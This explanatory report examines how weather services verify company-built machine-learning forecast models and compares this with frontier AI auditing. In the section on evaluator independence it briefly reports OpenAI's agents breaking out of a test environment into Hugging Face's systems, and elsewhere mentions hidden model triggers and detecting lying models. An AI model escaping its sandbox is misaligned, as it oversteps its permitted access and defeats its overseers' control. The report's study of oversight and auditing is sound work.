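# Can public agencies independently verify AI systems they depend on but did not build?

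## What does it mean to verify an AI system independently?

Independent verification, in the broadest sense, means that someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims. The checker can be anyone from a researcher who rescores published weather forecasts to an inspector with access to a company's internal records, and the two can support very different conclusions. Weather services are public bodies that issue official forecasts and warnings, or that produce forecasts for the bodies that do. For decades the larger ones wrote and ran their own forecast models. Since 2022 technology companies have built machine-learning models that rival or beat those models, and the services have had to work out how far to trust systems they did not make. Governments now have a similar problem with the general-purpose AI models of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

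### From observations to forecast

A weather forecast starts with observations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental body whose model is the usual standard of comparison. It receives about 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control, according to *From space to forecast* by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues. Most come from satellites, and the rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys.

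Even that many observations leave gaps over oceans and high in the atmosphere, which weather services fill with a short forecast made a few hours earlier. A computer corrects this forecast towards the new observations to produce the *analysis*, the best estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment. Meteorologists call this procedure data assimilation. ECMWF's *Data assimilation* explains that it runs as a cycle, in which each analysis is the starting point for the short forecast used in the next one.

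The physics-based model then solves equations for the conservation of momentum, mass and energy on a supercomputer. Each pass through the equations moves the forecast a few minutes ahead, according to *Using a computer model to make a forecast*, a guide from the Met Office, the UK's national weather service. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, a tiny error in the analysis can grow into a badly wrong forecast several days later. ECMWF therefore runs 51 forecasts at once, one from its best analysis and 50 with small changes to the starting state and the model. This set is called an *ensemble*, and its spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

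The Met Office's meteorologists, who number well over 300, carry out the last step. They compare the model's output with incoming observations and draw on what they know of earlier weather, as its *Forecasting the weather* describes. They can adjust the output where it looks unrealistic.

### The step the companies replaced

A machine-learning weather model replaces the physics-based model and leaves the rest of the chain unchanged. It learns from past weather how the atmosphere changes from one moment to the next, and contains no equations of motion. ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) notes that most current machine-learning weather models, including ECMWF's own, were trained on ERA5, a *reanalysis* that ECMWF produces. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by applying one fixed, modern assimilation system to decades of old observations, so that maps from 1985 and 2015 are comparable. ERA5 goes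 back to 1940 at a resolution of about 30 kilometres.

In training, the model receives the state of the atmosphere at one time and produces a guess at the state some hours later. The training procedure measures how far the guess lies from ERA5, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its *weights*) to shrink the difference, and repeats this many times over. The finished model is a single function M:

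X(t + 6 hours) = M(X(t))

where X is the state of the atmosphere. To forecast five days ahead, the computer applies M twenty times and feeds each output back in as the next input. Small errors build up along the way. Huawei's Pangu-Weather reduces the number of steps by using four separate models, for jumps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, as Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, explains; a five-day forecast then needs only five jumps. The whole calculation takes less than a minute on one graphics processor.

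Two ECMWF scientists published a first attempt at machine-learning weather forecasting in 2018, on a coarse grid of about 500 kilometres, and a public benchmark called WeatherBench followed. For the next few years the best such models did no better than a low-resolution version of ECMWF's physics-based model. According to *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting* (Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues, 2023), written by ECMWF staff, ECMWF concluded that machine learning was unlikely to reach daily use and was not a wise investment. Then, between February 2022 and April 2023, a run of papers overturned that judgement. Ryan Keisler published a model with scores competitive with those of the main US global model. Nvidia released FourCastNet, Huawei released Pangu-Weather, Google DeepMind released GraphCast, and Microsoft researchers released ClimaX, followed in 2024 by a larger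 model called Aurora.

So the services were outsiders to the new models. A service that writes its own model knows why each part is there and can trace a bad forecast back to the code. Nobody can read a company's model that way, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. Still, the services owned both the training data and the daily input of these systems, which is rare for public bodies that have to judge private systems. The training data, ERA5, came from ECMWF's physics-based model, and the company models needed an analysis from ECMWF or a similar centre to start each forecast.

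### Verification as meteorologists use the word

In meteorology, verification means comparing a forecast with what then happened, or with a good estimate of it. According to *Forecast verification*, a website that specialists in the subject maintain, meteorologists do this to monitor whether their forecasts are improving, find out what they are getting wrong, and compare forecasting systems.

For example, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each storm's position and maximum wind up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare every forecast with the "best track", a smoothed reconstruction of the storm's path and strength. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position. The best track is itself imprecise, by perhaps five to ten miles for a storm whose centre wobbled, but this hardly matters at long range because the average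 error of a five-day track forecast in 2025 was 162 nautical miles.

Error alone can mislead, since some storms are easier to forecast than others. NHC therefore also reports skill, which Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define as:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For storm tracks, the baseline is a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and how past storms moved, but no information about the present atmosphere. Suppose that in one season the baseline misses by 200 nautical miles on average and the forecast misses by 50. The skill is 100 × (200 − 50) / 200, or 75%. In the next season the storms move more predictably, so the baseline misses by 100 and the forecast by 40. Skill drops to 60% even though the forecast error fell, because the forecast improved less on the baseline. A forecast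 worse than the baseline has negative skill.

The choice of baseline matters, and NHC's is imperfect. From 1990 to 2009, the baseline's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in NHC's one-day track errors, but only 23% at five days. Cangialosi and colleagues consider it suitable for a whole season but less useful for a single storm. Meteorologists also use other measures of error, each with its own limitations.

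Anyone with the forecasts and the observations can calculate a weather model's skill score without relying on the developer. The observations are available within days of the forecast.

### Who chose, who ran, who interpreted, who published

AI policy uses the word "verification" more loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, which could include anything from a benchmark score to a promise about security. The paper is about frontier AI, which it defines as the most capable general-purpose models, no more than a year behind the best. Such a model can write software, answer questions about biology and operate a computer on its own, so no single error measure covers it. Governments that test these models include the UK, whose AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading systems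 before and after release, and the US, whose Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) evaluates them under voluntary agreements with developers.

The independence of such testing is a matter of degree. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) require that evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and findings, and can publish, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. Evaluators must also be able, in practice, to repeat the tests and continue testing over time. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that frontier companies now largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, how people interpret the results and what becomes public.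 For any check, we can ask who controls each of these four things.

Independence depends partly on who chose the test, because whoever picks it can pick one the system will pass. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers then investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions, all agreed in advance, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

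*Who ran the system?* The same investigators could not query the main model involved. Adan and colleagues describe a less obvious case, a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents among government institutes. Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model; Singapore and the UK led the testing. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined, evaluators who controlled the design of a test but not the means to run it never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and the coding involved judgement, but the pattern is what one would expect.

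Independent verification depends partly on who interprets the result, because two honest readers can take one score to mean different things. Huawei's developers presented Pangu-Weather's low errors as an advance on the best physics-based model. Bonavita, who works at ECMWF, attributed part of the advantage to Pangu-Weather's smoother maps, which lower the average error but lose detail. ECMWF has a rival model, and a weather service that compares a company's system with its own is not a neutral judge either. It helps that others can rescore both sides' forecasts.

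*Who could publish it?* In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. If a company can do this to an agency's report, the public may see only the findings the company accepts, even if the agency does everything else well.

An evaluator's independence can also be partial in less obvious ways. The Met Office chooses its own tests and publishes its own results, but Microsoft manages its supercomputer in the Microsoft cloud and also builds machine-learning weather models. Nothing suggests that this has affected any result, but it shows why Adan and colleagues say an evaluator should be independent of the infrastructure supplier as well as the developer.

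### What an outsider can check at each level of access

For a weather model, access comes in four main levels.

| What the outsider has | What the outsider can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts only | Whether the forecasts matched the weather | Past cases, altered inputs, anything the developer did not send |
| A copy of the weights, with code to run them | Any past date, any starting analysis, physical consistency | Whether the model saw the test cases in training |
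| The training data | Overlap between training and test, and kinds of weather the model rarely saw | Whether the described method really produces the model |
| The means to retrain: data, code, computers and staff | The developer's whole account of how the model works, and possible repairs | Little, apart from what it costs |

An agency that has only a model's forecasts can still learn much of what it needs to know, because forecasters most need a measure of the model's accuracy. But it can score only the forecasts it receives. NHC's comparison of track models for the 2025 Atlantic season leaves out the first two storms because Google DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available. An agency that has the model's weights can run its own experiments. Huawei's published tests of Pangu-Weather started the model from ERA5 reanalysis data. ECMWF's staff started it from the same initial conditions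 as their physics-based model, so that they could compare the two fairly.

A score alone doesn't show whether a model was trained on the data used to test it. If a model was trained on the weather of 2020, a good result on 2020 may be partly memory. ERA5 weather data is public, so anyone who knows which years a developer used for training can test the model on other years.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the different vocabulary used by people who test frontier AI. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs. This is a little more than receiving forecasts, because the evaluator picks the inputs, but sampling can't cover everything a person might type, and it has proved unreliable for finding hidden triggers in a model. *Grey-box* access adds a limited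 view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and often the chance to fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. *White-box* access lets the evaluator inspect and change all the internal activity. Even then, the weights usually stay on the developer's servers, so an evaluator may lose access when the arrangement ends, unlike a weather service that has its own copy of Pangu-Weather.

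Developers can also disclose more or less about training data, from a list of excluded topics to a detailed breakdown that evaluators can query. This information helps evaluators guess which dangerous abilities a model may have learned.

How much an auditor gains from seeing a model's internals depends on the audit. Goyal and colleagues simulated three audits, in which a small neural network played the auditor, and varied its view of the audited model's internals, the number of queries it could make and its own size. Queries and size mattered more than internal access for estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer who had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to something else. For detecting lies by four large language models, a single layer of internal activity gave most of the benefit. The first two audits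 used tiny models that the researchers had trained themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier systems. But an agency that can't get the internals can probably still do nearly as well in some cases with more queries and bigger computers.

### Good enough to use, or dangerous

A weather service that examines a company's model wants to know whether it is fit for use, meaning better than what forecasters have now for the decisions they make. Average scores help a great deal in judging this, but accuracy and usefulness differ. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but not useful. A model that places thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly and may still be valuable to a forecaster. A finding of fitness also applies only to one version and one use. Kalkar and colleagues would not automatically extend a finding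 from one version of a model to the next, or from drafting emails to screening job applicants.

AISI and CAISI mostly test whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. For these tests, the model's average performance hardly matters compared with the most a determined user could get out of it, and users can get more out of it with clever prompts, further training or added software tools. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) says it is an open scientific question how far tests can draw out a model's full abilities. The institute judged the science too young for its tests to certify a system as safe.

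A test that finds no dangerous behavior is weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model gives dangerous help on one attempt in a hundred, a tester who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing none. This assumes that the tester's attempts resemble an attacker's, which nobody can guarantee. Testers also have no record of real outcomes to check their results against, because they can't let a model cause a catastrophe. They use safer stand-in tasks instead, and then have to argue that those tasks measure the right thing.

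Doubt also has different consequences. A service can keep using its own forecasts if it distrusts a company's, but a government that distrusts a frontier model gains little by declining to buy it, because the danger comes from what other people do with it.

The two kinds of question overlap. A hurricane model can be excellent on average and still miss the one storm that intensifies overnight, so a service that relies on it needs to look for the worst case, much as AISI does.

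## On what terms did weather services get the models?

To find a model's worst cases, a weather service has to run the model on weather it picks itself, which it can do only if it has the model. From 2022, some companies published their weights for anyone to download. Google instead sent NHC finished forecasts through the 2025 hurricane season and published the weights the following summer. Companies also offer access through their cloud platforms, and NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather and the parent of NHC, has signed research agreements with smaller firms. These arrangements let the services check different things.

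### Published weights

In September 2023 ECMWF announced that it was running three outside models every day: Nvidia's FourCastNet, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast. It showed the results on its public charts pages beside its physics-based forecasts. In *How AI models are transforming weather forecasting* (2023), ECMWF explained that it wanted people who use forecasts in practice to see both kinds together and report whether the new ones were ready. Google DeepMind's team welcomed the live display as a step towards building trust in GraphCast.

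Because ECMWF had the weights, it could run all three models under the same conditions. Each started from ECMWF's own analysis and ran ten days ahead in six-hour steps on the same grid, according to ECMWF. However, Pangu-Weather doesn't forecast rain, and ECMWF ran a reduced version of FourCastNet that fit on one graphics processor, so FourCastNet's scores may understate what Nvidia could do.

ECMWF also gave away the software, *ai-models*. A single command downloads a model's weights, fetches the starting data and runs the forecast. This also works on a computer without a graphics processor, but may take several hours. According to the documentation, a user can choose another date, start from ERA5 instead of ECMWF's daily analysis, or supply their own file. So a forecaster could run the AI model on a storm that the physics-based model missed, or give it deliberately altered atmospheric data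 to see whether it responds sensibly.

At first, users of the tool needed an ECMWF account to get the daily analysis. In September 2024, ECMWF connected the tool to its open data, so anybody could run the models without an account (ECMWF 2024). By then the tool also covered Microsoft's Aurora and the Chinese model FuXi. Other agencies built on the tool too. NOAA's *NCEP Implementation of FourCastNet model using GDAS data as ICs* describes how NOAA used ECMWF's plug-in to run FourCastNet from American analyses. ECMWF has since stopped running the outside models itself.

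The developers attached different licences to their models, and some of them changed the terms later.

| Model | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 for the weights | Forbidden |
| FourCastNet (Nvidia) | BSD 3-Clause for the first version | Allowed |
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind) | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 for the weights at first, CC BY 4.0 now; Apache 2.0 for the code | Forbidden for the weights at first, now allowed |
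| Aurora (Microsoft) | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 in 2024, MIT now | Forbidden at first, now allowed |
| WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones (Google DeepMind) | CC BY 4.0 for the weights, Apache 2.0 for the code | Allowed |

CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, a Creative Commons licence, lets anyone copy, run and adapt the weights if they credit the source, make no commercial use of the material and release any adapted version on the same terms. *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues), the model's official repository, also states the commercial ban separately. Google DeepMind chose the same licence for GraphCast's weights, and Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) chose it for *Aurora*. Google and Microsoft have both since dropped the ban. Google now offers GraphCast as WeatherNext Graph, with weights under CC BY 4.0, which allows any use with credit. Microsoft has moved Aurora to the much looser MIT licence, according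 to its *Aurora Forecasting*, and confirms that this covers the weights as well as the code. Nvidia's model was open to companies from the start. *BSD 3-Clause License* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) lets anyone use and redistribute it if they keep the copyright notice, and Nvidia's *fourcastnet* model page describes the second version as "ready for commercial use".

None of these licences hinders verification. Anyone who downloads the weights can test them on anything and publish a bad result without the developer's permission. Many weather services sell some of their products, for example to airlines or energy companies. Such a service could score Pangu-Weather freely but would have to consider the commercial ban carefully before building a paid forecast on it.

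Canada's weather service avoided the licensing question by training its own weights. Its experimental GEML model follows GraphCast's design, but the service trained it on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2016 and then fine-tuned it on operational analyses for 2016 to 2021, according to *Experimental Global Environmental eMuLator (GDPS-GEML) data in GRIB2 format* from Environment and Climate Change Canada, the service's parent department. The service runs the model twice a day and has published the weights. It doesn't give the licence as its reason for retraining. The retraining also tested whether the published method produces a working model.

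Huawei published Pangu-Weather's trained weights and the code to run them, but only pseudocode, an outline of the program, for the method itself. Bi and colleagues estimate that repeating the training would take about 60 terabytes of ERA5 data and, for each of the system's four models, 3,000 days of computing on one graphics processor (an Nvidia V100). That is about 12,000 processor-days in total, or roughly two months on 192 processors. They also describe a "lite" recipe that needs about 1% as much computing, but they trained and tested it only on data for midnight Universal Time and say it would be hard to use for daily forecasting.

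### Forecasts sent by the developer

When Google launched its cyclone forecast website, Weather Lab, on 12 June 2025, NHC's forecasters were already seeing live predictions from the company's experimental model, according to Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025). The website shows 50 possible scenarios for each storm, up to 15 days ahead. NOAA announced a formal agreement with Google on 2 July, as MeriTalk's *NOAA Google Team Up to Tackle Hurricanes With AI* reports.

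Google and NOAA work under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a standard contract that US agencies use for joint research with companies. According to NOAA, Google hosts and maintains Weather Lab and sends near-real-time cyclone forecasts, which NOAA may evaluate, help improve and integrate into its own systems. NOAA supplies data and output from its own models and routinely evaluates Google's new and updated models. The two sides share progress and results with the public and other scientists.

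The text of the agreement does not appear to be public, and NOAA's announcement omits several terms that matter for independence. It doesn't specify how long the agreement lasts, what happens to the feed when the agreement ends, how much notice Google must give before changing a model mid-season, or who owns improvements that come from NHC's feedback. Most importantly, NOAA doesn't disclose whether Google may review, delay or redact an evaluation. NHC has published its scores for Google's model in its annual verification report, so any such right has not kept the main results from the public. Results have also come out jointly, in a *Nature* paper on the model co-written by John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who also write the verification report. The later discussion of staff and independence considers whether such joint work weakens the check.

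With only a feed, NHC could not rerun old storms or change the starting analysis. But receiving forecasts live had one advantage over receiving the weights. Google could not have trained the model on storms that had not formed yet, so NHC could test the forecasts without asking Google which years were in the training data.

Google DeepMind's Weather Lab opened with an archive of more than two years of historical cyclone predictions, which researchers could download and score. Google now offers these files together with the observed tracks, back to about 2023. Google produced the older predictions after the storms, so in 2025 outsiders had to trust that the model had not been trained on data from those storms. Before the season, Kate Musgrave's team at Colorado State University evaluated the model and judged it at least as skilful as the best operational models for track and intensity. Google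 DeepMind reported this finding in its launch announcement and said that Musgrave wanted to confirm it on live forecasts.

Other weather services had no agreement of their own, so they had to use the live data on the terms Google offered everyone. Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025) allowed any internal use, so a service could test the forecasts. It could also publish its findings if it attached a notice that the data was "not intended, validated, or approved for real world use", but it could not freely pass the live forecasts on to the public. Google could change or stop the feed at its own discretion, promising only to try to give reasonable notice, and could introduce fees with a month's warning. It capped its total liability at $500.

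The terms also barred residents of Japan, South Korea and Indonesia from using the live data, along with residents of places under sanctions such as Iran and North Korea. Google gives no reason. The University of Tokyo and the Japanese company Weathernews were helping to improve the models at the time, presumably under separate arrangements.

These restrictions applied to forecasts that related to the last 48 hours or to the future. According to Google, older data carried the CC BY 4.0 licence, and the company later shortened the wait to one hour. The wait hardly affects checks on accuracy, because nobody can score a forecast before the weather has happened, but it matters a great deal to a forecaster with a storm offshore. An agency outside the NOAA agreement could therefore verify Google's model quite thoroughly and still have no secure right to depend on it.

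### Weights after a season of use

On 6 August 2026 Google published the code and weights of its hurricane model. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the release includes WeatherNext Cyclones, which ran during the 2025 season, and WeatherNext 2, a later update that Google put into operation in October 2025. Anyone may adapt the models or use them for official forecasting. Google licenses the weights under CC BY 4.0, without the ban on commercial use that GraphCast first carried.

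By then NHC's forecasters had used the model for a full season and a second was under way, so the release came too late to inform the decision to start using it. It did allow outsiders to check the older claims. Google had trained several versions of the model, each on data up to a different year, and published them all. One version's data stops at the end of 2022, so it can forecast the storms of 2023 without having seen them. Another's stops at the end of 2023, and the data for the version that ran live in 2025 stops at the end of 2024. *WeatherNext Cyclones*, kashif's conversion of the weights for a widely used software library, lists these versions so that users can pick a year the model has not seen. An outsider can now rerun the 2023 forecasts and compare the results with Google's published figures. Unless they test on storms that formed after the release, they still have to take Google's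 word for when each version's training data ends.

Running the model doesn't require a supercomputer, but one forecast needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, according to kashif, more than most desktop graphics cards have. Google DeepMind reports that a 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of its own AI chips. In 2026, however, it began to give forecasters 1,000 scenarios for each storm instead of 50. At up to a minute per scenario, reproducing the set on one such chip would take as much as 17 hours, and the forecast would be out of date by then. One chip is therefore enough for a service to examine single cases, but replacing Google's feed would take dozens. For people without such hardware, Google also released a small version that runs in a free online notebook, on a grid four times coarser in each direction.

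The released models may soon be out of date. Weather Lab already shows global forecasts from WeatherNext 3, which is not on Google's list of open models. If Google continues this pattern, outsiders will be able to inspect the inner workings of an older model while forecasters look at the output of a newer one.

### Cloud access and smaller partners

Google also offers its models as a service, which it describes as including data feeds updated four times a day and forecasts on demand. For on-demand forecasts, the customer sets the number of scenarios and how far ahead to look, but the model stays on Google's computers. This gives a tester access close to the black-box access used in frontier AI evaluations. The conditions are stricter than those for the downloadable weights. Google Cloud customers must not use the models or their forecasts to develop a competing product, or try to reverse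 engineer the models. This would be awkward for ECMWF or the Met Office, which develop forecast models themselves and learn from other people's. Since August 2026 they can avoid the problem by running the open weights, at least for the versions Google has released. Microsoft similarly offers Aurora 1.5 both as downloadable weights and through managed access in its cloud, the latter for organisations that want data and operational support.

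NOAA's agreements with smaller companies divide the work differently. Under a CRADA with the start-up Silurian AI, NOAA's Atlantic Oceanographic and Meteorological Laboratory contributes expertise and observations, including aircraft measurements from inside hurricanes. Silurian uses these to refine its weather model, the Generative Forecast Transformer. The partners are also building a database of tropical cyclones for machine learning. NOAA expects its forecast centres to evaluate the refined model with the same tools they use for other operational models. The agency will then be testing a model that its own data and scientists helped to make, though the method seems fair. The announcement doesn't say whether NOAA will receive the model's weights.

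Under the agreement with Upstream Tech, NOAA's Office of Water Prediction will evaluate whether the company's AI-based river forecasts can support the office's operational work, which informs flood response and water management, according to NOAA's *TPO Newsroom*. The stated purpose is evaluation, and NOAA's short notice does not mention joint development or specify who may publish what.

Google was already a supplier to NOAA when the two made their hurricane agreement. Google Cloud notes that the agency moved its staff to Google's office software in 2011 and has long worked with the company on sharing environmental data.

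### An archive for people who run no model

Some researchers and smaller services have neither graphics processors nor an agreement. For them, the most useful arrangement may be the archive that Colorado State University's Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA) built with NOAA's Global Systems Laboratory. Radford and colleagues described it in 2025 in the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*. The archive holds reforecasts, which are forecasts for past dates made with a current model. Outsiders can download them and compare them with observations for the place or type of weather they care about, without running the model.

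Meteologix, a weather-map website, draws its Pangu-Weather maps from CIRA and NOAA's archive. New forecasts, which start from ECMWF's analysis, appear twice a day. CIRA and NOAA release the output as open data, even though Huawei forbids commercial use of the model's weights.

Google itself produced the historical predictions in Weather Lab's archive, whereas a university and a public laboratory produced those in the CIRA archive, so developers had no chance to leave out an embarrassing storm there. Users of the CIRA archive still depend on CIRA's choices, since they can't change the starting analysis or request a date that CIRA didn't run. Outsiders can build such an archive only if the developer publishes the model's weights or gives them the weights directly. The weights for WeatherNext Cyclones were not public until August 2026.

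### What the companies took from the public side

The developers also depended on public agencies for data. Huawei, Nvidia and Google DeepMind trained their models on ERA5, and Google DeepMind then fine-tuned GraphCast on ECMWF's operational data from 2016 to 2021. Microsoft trained Aurora on data that included ERA5, ECMWF forecasts, climate simulations, and NOAA analyses and forecasts. For its cyclone model, Google DeepMind combined nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data with NOAA's archive of historical storm tracks, which covers nearly 5,000 cyclones. The Atlantic part of that archive comes from NHC's best tracks, which Google DeepMind also used as the truth when it scored its forecasts.

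The companies also need a current analysis for every live forecast, because ERA5 appears with a delay. Bi and colleagues built Pangu-Weather to start from ERA5 or ECMWF's analysis and supported no other inputs. WeatherNext Cyclones also starts from ECMWF's operational analysis.

For a while this gave ECMWF some control over who could use the companies' models. According to openmeteo's *Exploring GraphCast*, when Google released GraphCast's code, most people still could not make live forecasts with it because they needed ECMWF's current data, which required a costly commercial licence. ECMWF then opened its data at the resolution GraphCast requires. This made it much easier for outsiders to test the models, since they could run them live from the same starting point as ECMWF.

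Open data also leaves public agencies with less to bargain with than their importance would suggest. They might have offered training data in return for model weights, a say in the tests, or notice of changes, but ERA5 was already free to download, and ECMWF asks users of its open data for little more than credit. Huawei could train on four decades of ECMWF's work without promising ECMWF any access to the result, though it published the weights anyway. NOAA's agreement with Silurian is closer to an exchange, because the agency prepares data specially for that company's model.

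## Who chose the benchmarks, and what do the scores leave out?

The companies used ECMWF's free data to train their models and start their forecasts. WeatherBench 2, the best-known test of those models, also scores them against ECMWF's ERA5 data, and most of the people who built that test worked for Google.

### A competitor's yardstick

*WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) offered a common dataset and simple error measures because early machine-learning studies were hard to compare without them. Its lead author, Stephan Rasp, was then at the Technical University of Munich. He was at Google by the time *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) presented a much larger successor. Of that paper's 18 authors, 15 worked at Google Research or Google DeepMind and three at ECMWF. One of them, Alvaro Sanchez-Gonzalez of DeepMind, also co-wrote the GraphCast paper. WeatherBench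 2 initially included six families of machine-learning models, three of them Google's. Google still uses the benchmark to report on its own models, as its *WeatherNext evaluations* describes.

Google designed the benchmark, hosted the data and scored its own models on it. There are good reasons to accept this arrangement. The protocol closely follows the one used by ECMWF and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency that coordinates weather services, so the measures were already familiar. ECMWF staff also helped to define the headline scores, according to Google Research (2023). These cover eight quantities, including the pressure pattern about five kilometres up, the temperature near the ground, wind speed and daily rain. The code, the truth data and most of the forecasts are public, so anyone can rescore those forecasts with a different measure. Several research groups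 have done so, and one found that GraphCast did worse than ECMWF's model on record-breaking weather, using forecasts from Google's own archive.

Google's influence lies more in the small choices, most of which Rasp and colleagues explain. They compare all forecasts on a grid of 1.5 degrees, about 170 kilometres at the equator, which is also the WMO's standard. This is fair to coarse models but hides the detail that finer ones add. They start the forecasts at midnight and noon Universal Time, partly because some of the comparison forecasts existed only for those hours. The ERA5 analysis for those hours includes observations from up to nine hours after the forecast starts, compared with three hours for the operational analysis, so models that start from ERA5 have the benefit of later observations. GraphCast's error was up to 5% lower with these start times than with 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. starts,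 when ERA5 includes observations from only three hours ahead.

The archive also limits what outsiders can test. When a team led by Zhongwei Zhang tested GraphCast and FuXi on extreme weather, the archive had GraphCast forecasts for only 2018 and 2020, and FuXi forecasts for only 2020. Zhang told Physics World that some of the newest company models are not public.

According to Google Research's *WeatherBench 2* website, the headline scores measure "some important but not all aspects of what makes a good forecast". Rasp and colleagues consider one year long enough for most average scores but too short to assess forecasts of hurricanes or heatwaves.

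### Why squared error rewards blur

Most of the headline scores for single forecasts are root mean squared errors:

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − truth)²)

The average covers every grid cell and every forecast in the test year, with cells near the poles weighted less because they are smaller. Squaring the errors makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

Suppose that 20 millimetres of rain fall in one grid cell and none in the cell next to it.

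| Forecast | Rain in the first cell (truth: 20) | Rain in the second cell (truth: 0) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The storm, one cell off | 0 | 20 | 400 + 400 = 800 |
| No rain | 0 | 0 | 400 + 0 = 400 |
| Half the rain in each cell | 10 | 10 | 100 + 100 = 200 |

Squared error penalizes a forecast twice if it puts a storm one cell away from where it occurs, once for the cell where rain fell and once for the cell where it didn't. That forecast scores worse than one that predicts no storm at all. A forecast of moderate rain over both cells scores best of the three, even though it describes any storm poorly.

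Google DeepMind also trained GraphCast to minimise squared error, so the model learned to forecast something close to the average of the possible futures. These futures differ more the further ahead the model forecasts, so their average gets smoother. Averaging physics-based forecasts has the same effect. At longer range, the mean of ECMWF's 50 ensemble members has a lower RMSE than its single high-resolution forecast, although the mean is not a state the atmosphere could be in.

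Rasp and colleagues scored rain forecasts with SEEPS, which sorts each day into dry, light or heavy and is designed to discourage hedging. ECMWF's high-resolution forecast came out best, ahead of the blurrier ones. When the researchers scored the rain forecasts with RMSE, the order reversed.

Blur also affects wind. Models usually forecast wind as two numbers, one for the west–east direction and one for south–north. If half the possible futures have a westerly wind of 10 metres per second and half an easterly of the same strength, the average is no wind. GraphCast's wind speeds were too low on average, and the error grew at longer range, even though neither number was biased on its own. Pangu-Weather did not have this problem, so a model trained on average errors doesn't always have it.

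### Scoring a range of futures

An ensemble doesn't have to average anything, because each member can put a sharp storm in a different place. To score the whole set, meteorologists use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the observed value, X and X′ are two members drawn at random from the ensemble, and E is the average over all such draws. The score is the average distance between a member and the observed value, minus half the average distance between two members. The subtraction keeps the score from penalizing an ensemble for spread that reflects real uncertainty. Lower scores are better. A single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is the absolute error.

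An ensemble for the same two cells could have half its members put the 20 millimetres in the first cell and half in the second. In each cell, a member is wrong by 10 on average, and two random members differ by 10 on average. The CRPS is the average error minus half the average difference, which is 10 − 5 = 5 per cell, or 10 in total. The sharp ensemble now scores better than the single blurred forecast of 10 in each cell, which scores 20, and the single storm in the wrong place, which scores 40.

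Several newer machine-learning models produce ensembles. Google DeepMind's GenCast generates its ensemble members with a method similar to the one AI image generators use, and the company trained WeatherNext 2 directly on a version of the CRPS.

The CRPS also has a gap, because WeatherBench 2 computes it separately for each cell. Suppose half the members of an ensemble put 20 millimetres in both cells and the other half put none in either. This ensemble also scores 10. But for a river that drains both cells, it forecasts either a flood or nothing, whereas every member of the earlier ensemble forecasts the same total amount of water. Rasp and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilistic scores ignore links across space and time, and that they don't focus on extreme weather.

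### Record-breaking weather

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, August 2025) tested machine-learning models on weather beyond anything in their training period. *Science Advances* published a peer-reviewed version in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The study took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each land grid cell and calendar month, then looked for later cases beyond those limits. It found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone, though one heatwave can produce many records in neighbouring cells.

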